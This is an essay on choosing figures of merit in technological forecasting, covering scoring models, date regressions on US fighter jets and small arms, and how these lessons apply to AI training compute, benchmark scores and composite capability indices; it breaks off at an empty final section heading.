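# Figures of merit in technological forecasting and the choice of AI capability metrics

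## Martino's measures of technology and how a scoring model is built

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and processes will be able to do, and when. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Private firms took it up in larger numbers during the 1960s and 1970s. Much of the work consists of extending trends. To plot a trend, the forecaster first has to choose a figure of merit, a single number that represents how good a device or system is and allows comparison between devices and across years. The choice looks easy for a lamp but harder for a fighter aircraft, which has to be fast, agile and long-ranged at once. People who track artificial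 intelligence face a similar problem when they choose between training compute, benchmark scores and the length of task a system can finish.

Joseph Martino's textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*, published in 1972, with new editions in 1983 and 1993, discusses this choice at length. Martino was a US Air Force colonel who had done doctoral study in mathematics and statistics at Ohio State University. After leaving the service in 1975, he worked at the University of Dayton Research Institute until 1993, according to a profile in the Sidney Daily News. He wrote the book for decision makers, as its title suggests. *Logical Design of a Decision Support System to Forecast Technology* (Williams and Partridge, 1984), a master's thesis by two US officers, quotes his remark that planning "deals with actions to be taken in the present", so on his view a forecast is useful when it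 improves a decision made today.

Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007), in *Technological Forecasting*, credit Martino's 1983 edition with the rule that a forecast must specify a technology, a parameter of that technology, a time horizon and a probability. An invented example is "there is a 70% chance that by 2032 a shop will sell an LED lamp giving 250 lumens per watt". The forecast needs a date because otherwise it can never turn out wrong, and it needs a parameter to define what would count as success.

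### Choosing a parameter

The lamp also shows the difference between functional and technical parameters. A functional parameter measures what a technology does for its user, such as the light a lamp gives per watt of electricity. A technical parameter is a quantity the designer sets to get that performance, such as the temperature of the filament. Filament temperature matters to engineers because a hotter filament gives more light per watt but burns out sooner. LEDs have no filament, so a plot of filament temperature would have ended just as lighting began to improve quickly, whereas light per watt can be plotted for both kinds of lamp.

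Alan Porter and co-authors include this point in their three restrictions on technology indicators in the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* (the section is online at O'Reilly as *Developing Science, Technology, and Social Indicators*). The indicator must measure how well the technology performs its function. It must apply both to the new technology and to any older one it replaces. There must also be enough data to compute past values, which they say is often the most limiting condition. When the ideal indicator lacks data, they accept a substitute, and they mention a study of high-technology development among nations that used sales in place of production.

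An older list of criteria comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the early work in the field. In *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*, Novick and Pardee (1969) say a measure should be comprehensive, easy to measure, probably accurate and tied to a need a user has specified, such as range, speed or payload. They prefer a single variable if it can represent progress adequately, and they advise against using more than three or four.

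They also want the forecaster to work out how the chosen measure depends on other factors, but they see a difficulty, because the factor that limited past progress may not limit future progress. In aircraft design, for example, engine thrust may hold back progress at one range of speeds and heat-resistant material at a higher one. This is another reason to prefer a functional parameter such as aircraft speed, which means the same thing whichever component is the bottleneck.

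### Record-holders or all products

After choosing a parameter, a forecaster must decide whether to plot record-holding devices, a typical product, or everything on sale. Studies of long-run progress often use record-holders. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) cites one such study, in which the data are record-breaking performances from many designs and factories across 28 technological domains.

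The two series can look very different. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured the gap using about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they took the 99th percentile of each year's products and defined the frontier as the highest value reached so far. Where a lower number is better, they used the 1st percentile and the lowest value. Using a percentile prevents one mistyped catalogue entry from setting the record, but it also excludes a genuine one-off. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, the median share of products that came within three quarters of the frontier was 1.46%. Loosening the band to half the frontier raised the share only to 4.35%.

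The gap between leading and typical products also tends to grow. Across a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong compared leading products, this time using the 95th percentile, with the middle of the market. The ratio grew in 179 series, shrank in 24 and did not change in one, and in the median series it grew by a factor of about 2.4. So a forecaster who plots the leaders will usually draw a steeper line than one who plots the typical product. The typical product can even go backwards. For field-programmable gate arrays, a kind of reconfigurable chip, the frontier for logic cells did not move in nine of the years studied. In those years the typical value among the lower three quarters of products fell by about 36% on average, because manufacturers had added small chips to their catalogues.

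The frontier series is the right one for forecasting what engineers will be able to build, but a forecast of what buyers will be using needs the whole population of products, ideally weighted by sales, which the catalogues do not record. Data on the rest of the market did little to help predict the frontier. M'Hamdi and Jeong trained one model on four variables describing the frontier's own history and another on those four plus twenty describing products and manufacturers, then tested both on later years. The larger model did worse in 15 of 19 test years. This evidence is limited to electronic components and those twenty variables, but it suggests that a record-holder series loses less information than one might fear.

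A frontier series moves in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 63 episodes in which a frontier advanced by more than about 26% between observations, and 49 of them lasted a single year. A smooth curve through such data may describe two decades well but predict the next year poorly.

The forecaster has to apply the same rule to every data point. Novick and Pardee say this consistency should extend to stages of development. A performance level may first exist as a calculation that breaks no physical law, then as a small-scale test, then as a prototype, and only years later as a production unit. In many cases, they suggest plotting the date when enough full-scale tests have shown that the approach works. If a series uses production units for old devices and laboratory versions for new ones, some of the progress it shows will be an artefact of mixing the stages.

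### Building a scoring model

Few devices have only one function that matters. Lamp buyers want light per watt, but they also want a lamp that lasts. One response is to plot each parameter separately. Another is to combine them into a composite measure, and when the forecaster chooses its form and weights by judgement, usually that of experts, the composite is a scoring model. (Martino himself compared two composite measures on fighter aircraft in 1993.)

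Williams and Partridge set out a procedure for building a scoring model, and they intended a computer to guide a manager through the steps. One of their applications, used here as an example, was the choice between satellites, landlines and microwave links for government communications.

1. The user lists the factors that matter, such as capacity, vulnerability to attack and cost of maintenance.
2. The user strikes out duplicates. Capacity in messages per hour and the time needed to clear a fixed backlog are close to being the same factor, and keeping both would count it twice.
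3. The user groups the remaining factors and decides which to add and which to multiply.
4. The user assigns weights to the groups and to individual factors.
5. Desirable factors go in the numerator and undesirable ones, such as cost, in the denominator.
6. The user puts everything on comparable scales. Judgements get a mark from zero to nine. For measured quantities, the user assigns the average a value of choice and places the other values around it in fractions of a standard deviation.

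Adding factors lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Multiplying them treats each factor as necessary, which is often more accurate, since a link that carries no traffic is useless however little it costs to run. Williams and Partridge warn that if a multiplying factor is zero, everything it multiplies becomes zero too. On a scale that starts at zero, one severe judge can therefore reduce a device's whole score to zero. Weights in a product have to be applied as exponents, because multiplying one factor by three triples every device's score and doesn't change how the devices compare.

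A percentage growth rate computed from the scores has no meaning outside the model, because it depends on the scale the user chose. Suppose an improvement of one standard deviation earns one point. A device that starts at the average and improves by that much gains 20% if the user set the average at 5, but only 2% if the user set it at 50, even though both settings rank the devices identically on that factor. Adding new devices to the data also changes the average and standard deviation, which changes the scores of old devices. The method is therefore better suited to choosing among three communications links today than to building a series that covers forty years.

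A product of powers avoids this difficulty if every parameter has a true zero. Suppose device A has speed 4 and range 1, device B has speed 2 and range 2, and the score is speed^w × range^(1−w), where w is the weight on speed.

| Weight on speed | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.00 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | tie |
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 2.00 | B |

Measuring range in a unit one tenth the size changes the ranges to 10 and 20 and raises both scores by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With a weighted sum, the ranking can change with the unit. With equal weights, A wins by 2.5 to 2.0 on the original numbers, but B wins by 11 to 7 when range is in the smaller unit.

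Measuring A and B can't determine w, because w expresses what the user wants. The two devices might even come from the same workshop in the same year, one tuned for speed and the other for range. Novick and Pardee describe this kind of trade-off in propulsion, where engineers have to choose, to some extent, between long life and high acceleration. They ask the forecaster to state an assumption, for instance that all future improvement will go into acceleration, or that the two will rise in a constant ratio. Without one, the forecaster can mistake a shift in what customers order for a change in the state of the art.

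### How the weights set the trend

Weights do more than decide which device leads. Suppose that speed grows at a continuous 10% a year and range at 2%. The logarithm of the score is w times the logarithm of speed plus (1−w) times the logarithm of range, so the score's growth rate is the same weighted average of the two rates:

growth rate of score = w × 10% + (1−w) × 2%

At w = 0.7 the score grows at 7.6% a year and doubles in about 9 years. At w = 0.3 it grows at 4.4% and doubles in about 16. The forecaster who uses 0.7 expects the score to reach ten times its present value in about 30 years, and the one who uses 0.3 expects it in about 52. They use the same data and method and make the same forecasts for speed and range, so their answers differ only because they disagree about how much a user values each.

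The disagreement grows with the gap between the two growth rates. If speed and range both grew at 6%, every value of w would give 6%, so the choice of weights would affect the ranking of devices but not the trend. A forecaster can therefore compare the growth rates before convening any experts, to see whether the weights matter enough to debate.

Novick and Pardee suggest keeping such schemes crude. For three characteristics, they offer a short list of whole-number weights, from 1, 1, 1 to 2, 3, 3, and they propose that a characteristic more than three times as important as the others should be used alone. The rule is a sensible guard against false precision, but it can change the measured growth rate. In the invented case, weights of three to one give growth of 8% a year, and dropping range altogether gives 10%.

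Adding the parameters produces a different distortion. If speed and range both start at 1 and the forecaster takes their plain average, the average grows at 6% in the first year. After twenty years, speed is so much larger than range that it dominates the average, which is now growing at about 8.7%, so the chart shows acceleration even though neither parameter's growth rate has risen.

### Extending the series

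Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values and extending it into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that did this. It found that growth curves, which are S-shaped and rise towards a fixed upper limit, remained popular alongside newer machine-learning methods.

The simplest candidate is the exponential, y = y₀·e^(rt), in which y grows by the same proportion every year. Its logarithm is a straight line with slope r, so the forecaster can plot the logarithms, fit a line and extend it to future years. In a 1991 chapter reprinted in Mulder's *Technology & the Future*, Porter and co-authors observe that exponential growth often holds for a period and then continues at a different rate. They also describe how a series of technologies can produce a long exponential even though each one levels off. As one design's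 S-shaped curve flattens, a successor takes over, and the curve drawn across all of them keeps rising. The forecaster can see this overall curve only by using a parameter that applies to every design.

For a single technology with a ceiling, the usual choice is the Pearl curve:

y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

Here L is the upper limit, b sets how fast the curve climbs and a fixes where it stands at time zero. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when y reaches half of L, and slow near the top. To fit it, the forecaster divides L by y and subtracts 1, which leaves (L − y)/y = a·e^(−bt). Taking logarithms gives

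ln((L − y)/y) = ln a − bt

which is a straight line in t. Ordinary regression then supplies a and b. But the left-hand side contains L, so the forecaster must have a value for the limit before computing a single point.

Porter and co-authors call it bad practice to fit L to the data as well, by trying many values and keeping the best fit. They credit Martino's 1983 edition with the reason, which is that the upper limit barely affects early data. The three invented curves below illustrate this. All start at 1 with b, or the exponential rate, equal to 0.1 a year.

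| Year | Pearl curve, L = 100 | Pearl curve, L = 1,000 | Exponential, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 6.95 | 7.34 | 7.39 |
| 60 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

The two Pearl curves differ by less than 2% after ten years, which is well within the scatter of most real series, but by year 60 one is more than three times the other.

Williams and Partridge were less strict about curve-fitting. Their system would fit five functions, including the Pearl curve and the similar Gompertz curve, and extrapolate the one that correlated best with the data, because they thought managers would find this simple and intuitive. Porter and co-authors reject that procedure too, and the table supports them. A forecaster at year 20 with slightly noisy data would be choosing between 80 and 403 based on measurement error.

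The limit has to come from outside the series, from physics or from knowledge of the market. Williams and Partridge give the speed of light as a ceiling for spacecraft, and for cable television the point at which every household with a set has a connection. Porter and co-authors note that this second ceiling rises as more households get televisions. A limit is harder to set for a scoring model, since no law of nature limits a score. If speed and range each have a known ceiling, the score's ceiling is one ceiling raised to the power w times the other raised to the power 1−w, so the weights the experts chose determine the limit as well as the slope.

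## Composite measures tested on fighter aircraft and small arms

In a scoring model, experts choose the weights, which then determine the trend. A forecaster can avoid disputes over the weights by estimating them from historical data, as Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson did for jet engines in 1973 in work for the RAND Corporation. Their method, a date regression, finds the combination of characteristics that best predicts the year each device appeared. If later engines ran hotter and gave more thrust for their weight, the fitted equation estimates an engine's date from its temperature, thrust and weight.

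*Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs* (Nelson and Timson, 1974) calls this date the "time of arrival" of a level of performance and uses it to estimate what a new engine would cost to develop and build. RAND measured temperature, weight, pressure, fuel consumption and thrust (Birkler and Nelson, 1978, *Development, acquisition, and operating and support cost methods for aircraft turbine engines*). *An Approach to the Life-Cycle Analysis of Aircraft Turbine Engines* (Nelson, 1979) describes a version fitted to 26 military engines, each dated by the quarter in which it passed a 150-hour qualification test. The predicted date minus the actual one shows how far an engine was ahead of the trend. If an engine passed in 1960 with performance that the equation assigns to 1964, it was four years ahead.

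In a date regression, the weight on a characteristic is the number of years associated with one more unit of it in the data, and does not depend on what users want. The composite is therefore in years rather than points on an arbitrary scale. Switching from miles to kilometres changes the weight but not the date, which removes the unit problem of weighted sums. However, a characteristic that users care about a great deal gets no weight if it did not change over the period.

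### Martino's 26 fighters

In 1993 Martino applied a scoring model and a date regression to the same 26 US fighter jets, first flown between 1944 and 1982. He had seventeen characteristics to choose from, but the regression could use only four. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, who reused his data, explain that there were few aircraft and that the characteristics were highly correlated. If faster jets nearly always have more powerful engines, a regression can't tell whether speed or thrust accounts for the date, and small changes in the data swing the weights. Martino picked the four by combining knowledge of aircraft with stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how much they improve the fit. His equation was:

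year of first flight = 1938.74 + 5.431 × maximum Mach number + 4.036 × flying hours between failures + 0.002 × payload (lb) + 0.178 × missile range (miles)

The missiles are those a pilot can fire at targets beyond visual range. For a hypothetical jet that reaches Mach 2, flies two hours between failures, carries 2,000 lb and has 20-mile missiles, the four terms add 10.9, 8.1, 4.0 and 3.6 years to the constant, which dates the jet to 1965. In the equation, an increase of one Mach number counts for as much as about 30 more miles of missile range or roughly 2,700 lb more payload. These exchange rates describe how designs changed over four decades, and a pilot might not accept any of the trades.

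The two methods gave similar results overall but disagreed about some aircraft. The correlation among characteristics that hampered the regression probably explains much of the agreement. When most characteristics improve together, the aircraft rank in roughly the same order whatever the weights, so the agreement is weak evidence that either set of weights was right. After examining the aircraft with poor predictions, Martino slightly preferred the scoring model, despite its dependence on an expert's weights, because it could use more information.

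The F-5E, one of the problem aircraft, flew earlier than either method predicted, which made it look ahead of its time. But its range was only 120 miles, the shortest of all 26 aircraft. Inman and colleagues explain that its designers achieved impressive figures on the four characteristics by sacrificing range, which the regression left out, so the short range did not count against it. The scoring model could include more characteristics and still dated the F-5E too late, so a longer list was not enough to correct the error.

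Alexander had come to doubt the approach by then. Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, estimated equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They concluded that omitted variables made it "an uncertain undertaking" to use product characteristics as a shortcut to measuring performance. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Measuring technological trends*, used date regressions to compare countries. They estimated that US fighters were on average about two years ahead of Soviet and Russian ones, and that the F-22 put the US about 20 years ahead. Omitting a characteristic from the equation could overstate or understate such a gap, just as omitting range made the F-5E look better than it was.

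### Forecasting from 1960

Martino fitted his regression to all 26 jets, so its fit is weak evidence of how well it would have forecast. Inman and colleagues therefore ran a hold-out test. They imagined a US defence analyst at the start of 1960 who has the specifications of seven fighters wanted over the next 22 years and must predict when each will first fly.

They refitted Martino's equation to the 19 jets flown before 1960. The refitted equation accounted for 94% of the variation in first-flight dates (R² = 0.94), with a standard error of 3.2 years. Most of the weights were fairly close to Martino's, but the weight on missile range nearly doubled, from 0.178 to 0.342 years per mile. An extra 30 miles of missile range moves a jet's predicted first-flight date by about five years under Martino's equation and about ten under the refitted one.

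They tested the regression against a frontier method called technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis, which needs no fixed set of weights. The method compares each jet with the best weighted mix of the jets available at the time. If no mix outperforms it, the jet is on the frontier. The forecaster then measures how quickly later jets overtook earlier frontier jets and averages the results into a yearly rate of progress. To predict when a future jet will appear, the forecaster calculates how far it exceeds the current frontier and how long progress at that rate would take to close the gap. *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting* (Lim, Anderson and Inman, 2014) gives an example in which a planned product performs at 10 and the best mix of existing products at 6, a ratio of 1.67. If the frontier improves by 15% a year, closing the gap takes ln(1.67)/ln(1.15),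 or about 3.7 years. Adding this to the average release date of the products in the mix gives the forecast.

| Aircraft | Actual first flight | Regression forecast | Frontier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1959.3 | 1964.0 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1962.6 | 1977.0 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1976.3 | 1978.0 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1967.6 | 1974.0 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1967.8 | 1971.8 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1971.8 | 1976.4 |
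| F-20 | 1982 | 1975.1 | 1977.8 |

The regression's predictions were off by about 6.5 years on average, roughly twice its standard error on the early jets. Six of the seven aircraft flew later than predicted, and the predicted date for the F-4E had already passed when the imaginary analyst made the forecast. The regression still put those six in the right order, with only the F-5E out of place. The measure therefore remained a good way to rank aircraft, even though its earlier relationship to flight dates no longer held. The four characteristics may have improved more slowly after 1960, or designers may have turned to qualities the equation didn't count, but seven aircraft are too few to tell which.

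The frontier method beat the regression, missing by an average of about 3.7 years, but it wrongly placed the F-14 after the F-15, F-16 and F-18. It also did no better on average than a guess that used no information about the aircraft. The analyst in the scenario knew that the seven jets would arrive over the next 22 years, and guessing the midpoint, 1971, for all of them would also have missed by an average of 3.7 years.

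Lim and colleagues reran the analysis and found that the forecasts were not unique either, because different mixes of old jets could match the same new one equally well. The mix for the F-14 could date from 1953 or 1956, giving a forecast of 1977 or 1980. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.7 to 4.4 years, depending on the rule for breaking ties, and without a rule the average depended on the software. The rerun lists only 12 jets from before 1960 but reproduces the 2006 frontier forecasts, so the original frontier analysis may have used fewer early aircraft than the regression did.

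Inman and colleagues compare the methods on only seven aircraft and report two conflicting sets of p-values for the difference in accuracy. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally accurate.) The p-values are 7% for absolute errors and 13.7% for squared errors in the text, but 0.85% and 1.3% in the table. The larger figures match a conference version of the paper, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005), in *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, which used an earlier variant of the frontier method that missed by 4.4 years. Recalculating the absolute-error test from the 2006 forecasts gives the table's 0.85%, so the text probably kept the old numbers by mistake.

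The test also used information that a forecaster in 1960 would not have had. Martino chose the four characteristics in 1993, when he knew about all 26 jets, and an analyst in 1960 might have chosen others. The test assumed that this analyst knew the true specifications of aircraft up to 22 years in the future. It therefore measured whether a method could predict when a given design would fly, which is easier than predicting what would be flying in 1980.

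Inman and colleagues could not test the scoring model because any expert they asked for weights would know what happened after 1960. They also point out that the list of characteristics omits stealth, which would probably have to be added for fighters after 1982. A measure of radar profile could represent it, although secrecy might make the data hard to get. An analyst in 1960 would have had little reason to include stealth, whichever method they used.

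A larger sample does not eliminate scatter. Miller and Peterson (1996), in *Reexamining Technology Measurement in the Portable Microcomputer Industry*, report that their earlier date regression on more than 300 microcomputers had an R² of 0.82, but that its predictions varied widely for certain years. They later built a scoring model for portable computers. Peterson and Miller (1998), in *Measuring the Evolution of Microcomputer Technology*, call this model "highly subjective" but useful with caution.

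### Eight centuries of small arms

In *Anticipating the Next Technology*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) extended the date regression much further back in time. They collected data on about 120 infantry weapons from 1200 to 2018, including bows, crossbows, muskets and assault rifles, and found no accepted measure of performance that covered them all. One obvious candidate, muzzle energy (the kinetic energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon), does not rise steadily over time. From their data, it is about 110 joules for a longbow of 1180, about 3,350 for a Brown Bess musket of 1722 and only about 1,660 for an M27 assault rifle of 2008.

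So they looked for a combination of characteristics that does follow a regular path through time, and called it a figure of regularity (FoR):

FoR = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is muzzle velocity in metres per second, D is effective range in metres, M is projectile mass in kilograms and R is the maximum rate of fire in rounds per minute. They fixed the exponent on velocity at 2 so that part of the formula would be muzzle energy, ½MV². The remaining factors strongly reward range, reward rate of fire less, and penalize heavy projectiles (M^−0.39), which limit how much ammunition a soldier can carry. The base-10 logarithm of the figure is about 1.5 for the longbow, 3.0 for the Brown Bess and 6.0 for the M27.

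The original date regression assumes exponential growth. Kott and colleagues tried five time curves and refitted the exponents for each.

| Time curve | R² | Exponent on range | Exponent on mass | Exponent on rate of fire | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.942 | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponential | 0.955 | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 11.2% |
| Cubic exponential | 0.950 | 2.70 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 17.9% |
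| Double exponential | 0.955 | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 11.4% |
| Two exponentials, with a break at 1832 | 0.961 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 15.3% |

They preferred the quadratic exponential, in which the logarithm of the figure grows with the square of the number of years since 1200. On that curve, the figure grew by about 0.8% a year in 1400 and about 3% a year in 2000.

All five curves fit almost equally well, but they imply different weights for the characteristics that make a weapon advanced. The Brown Bess fired 3 rounds a minute and the M27 fires 700. That increase multiplies the figure of merit by 1.1 under the exponential curve and by about 150 under the cubic one. In *Discovering a Regularity*, a preprint of the study, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) lean towards excluding the exponential curve because an exponent of 0.02 on rate of fire is implausible, given how much effort gunmakers put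 into increasing that rate. This is reasonable, but it brings back expert judgement about weights, which the regression was meant to replace.

A more basic problem is that the fitting procedure picks the exponents that make the figure follow a smooth curve, so the smoothness of the result can't be evidence that small arms improved smoothly. A high R² shows that the four characteristics predict a weapon's date well, but many things can do that without measuring quality. A serial number, for example, can date a rifle very precisely without measuring how well it shoots.

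Kott and colleagues' best evidence against this objection is their test of the model's forecasts for later centuries. They fitted the model to data available in 1800 and forecast 1800–1900 and 1800–2015, then fitted it to data available in 1900 and forecast 1900–2015. The average error for the quadratic exponential was 11.2%. The test counts as evidence because the relation between characteristics and dates could have broken down when repeating rifles arrived, but it largely held.

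It is harder to say how closely the trend held. The 11.2% error apparently refers to the logarithm, since individual weapons lie off the fitted curve by factors of about two. For a modern rifle with a logarithm near 6, an 11% error would put the figure itself off by a factor of four or five. These errors were also used to help choose among the five curves, so the 11.2% partly reflects selecting the curve that fit best. The characteristics and the break at 1832 were also chosen with knowledge of the whole history.

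Even a perfect check would show only that the figure follows a trend over time. In the preprint, Kott and colleagues leave open whether it measures performance, and they warn that raising it will not by itself produce a better weapon. Their forecast for 2050 is therefore a forecast of the figure, and not necessarily of performance. The curve puts the logarithm at 6.97 in that year, about 0.80 above the best weapon in their data, which is a sixfold rise in the figure. They then ask whether known research could produce that rise. A 10% rise in velocity would add 0.08, a 70% rise in range from computer-assisted aiming 0.54, and a bullet 80% heavier 0.16, for a total of 0.78. The close match depends on the 70% assumed for range, since they consider increases of anywhere from 50% to 100% plausible, and those would give totals from 0.65 to 0.95.

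## Training compute, benchmark scores and composite AI indices

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) choose between the same kinds of measure as forecasters of fighter aircraft and rifles. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is a technical parameter. Developers increase it to improve performance, as engine designers raise operating temperature, but it doesn't matter in itself to someone who wants a program debugged. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, measures something closer to what that person wants. Composite indices combine many benchmark scores into one number.

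### Training compute

Analysts can estimate training compute for almost any neural network by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, so the data go back a long way. Training compute also has no built-in maximum. Companies order chips and build data centres well before they train a model, so forecasters can often estimate the compute of future models before anyone knows what those models will do.

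The hard part is getting from compute to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the link using a capability score, C, built from many benchmarks by a method described below. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a C of 1.60 and its GPT-5 a C of 2.65. The model is

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute then adds about 0.39 to C, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

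Among leading models, however, b also rose by about 0.3 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, and a developer can match a three-year-old model with less than a two-hundredth of its compute. Leading models gained 0.55 a year in total, so a plot of compute would miss more than half of the improvement. (By the same equation, the rest corresponds to compute growing a little over fourfold a year.)

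The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone give an estimate of fourfold and the LLaMA 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers would use in 2029 could predict only roughly how capable the resulting models would be.

Later stages of training weaken the link further. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It made R1 by training V3's underlying model further on problems with checkable answers. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite published by the research group Epoch AI. Leading models without this kind of training took about a year to gain as much.

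R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so part of its gain comes from computation done when people use it. Users can often choose how much of this computation a model does. AIgazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 67 with medium reasoning and 73 with the highest setting on another composite, although its training compute is the same in both cases.

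The compute figures also have gaps. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because their totals don't include the compute spent on the larger model. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Forecasters therefore have the least compute data for recent models, where they need it most.

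### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so equal improvements in a model eventually produce smaller increases in its score. A forecaster can correct for this by plotting the log-odds of the score p, ln(p/(1−p)), which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In this table, the ratio triples with each row.

| Score | Right answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
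|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 96% | 27 | 3.30 |

The steps are equal in log-odds but add 25, 15 and then about 6 points to the score. Someone watching the raw score would think progress was slowing.

Converting a score to log-odds is the same transformation that turns a Pearl curve into a straight line, with the limit set at 100%. The forecaster no longer has to guess the limit, but the true limit may be lower because benchmarks contain mistakes. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. A model scoring 94% would then have log-odds of 2.75 with an assumed limit of 100%, and 4.54 with the true limit. Such errors seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

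A change in test conditions can also look like progress. In the paper that introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, the best model scored 8% (Phan and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rise of about three steps on the log-odds table, but the newer model had tools and the older ones did not, so the rise reflects both better models and the use of tools. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a refined set of 1,000 questions without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under Novick and Pardee's rule about treating every data point alike, these results would go on separate charts.

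FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, shows how quickly models can approach a benchmark's maximum score. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his August 2025 forecast that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

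Todd gives two reasons for the miss. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated how fast a low score can climb. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to treat the rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. Forecasting in log-odds would have prevented only the second mistake. His forecasts imply that the ratio of right answers to wrong ones would nearly triple each year after 2026, but it rose more than twentyfold in about nine months.

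Models have now reached the top of FrontierMath's scale, which is a limit of the test rather than of their mathematical ability. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier. By October 2026, as Todd describes, AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. A growth curve fitted to FrontierMath scores would show mathematical ability levelling off in the same months.

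A benchmark can be designed to last longer, but it will then be less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models well within a narrow range of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range, but few questions measure any one level of ability, so the results are noisier.

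### An index with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index deals with saturation by replacing its tests. It is a scoring model, a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25% of the score, and each test for 5% to 15%.

The way a test's scores are scaled also affects its influence on the index, which the official weights don't show. In one test, AA-Briefcase, models carry out business projects and receive an Elo rating, as chess players do. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to put it on the same scale as the other tests. Since the test has an official weight of 15%, an improvement of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that without changing the official weight.

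The index adds up its category scores, so a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total, but the two models would not be equally useful to a laboratory or an office. Artificial Analysis scores some individual tests more strictly. In one office automation test, a model that breaks a safeguard gets zero for the task, no matter how much of it the model completed.

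Changing the tests helps an index distinguish the leading models, but it makes scores from different versions hard to compare. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0 at its highest reasoning setting. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 replaced three tests that top models had largely mastered, and that GPT-5.2 scored 51 on it at the same setting. By June 2026 the index had reached version 4.1, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60. A chart joining 73, 51 and 60 would show a fall and a recovery that never happened. Rerunning older models on the new tests would make the scores comparable, but only as far back as the earliest models that can answer some of the questions.

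Index makers also disagree about whose needs the weights should represent. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and accounting, with each ability weighted by how often it appears in that profession's tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that broad indices should not follow the existing pattern of work, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. An employer choosing software for today's staff has reason to prefer the first approach. The second suits someone tracking the most advanced models, but it makes the measure depend on a forecast of where AI will matter.

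### An index with estimated difficulty

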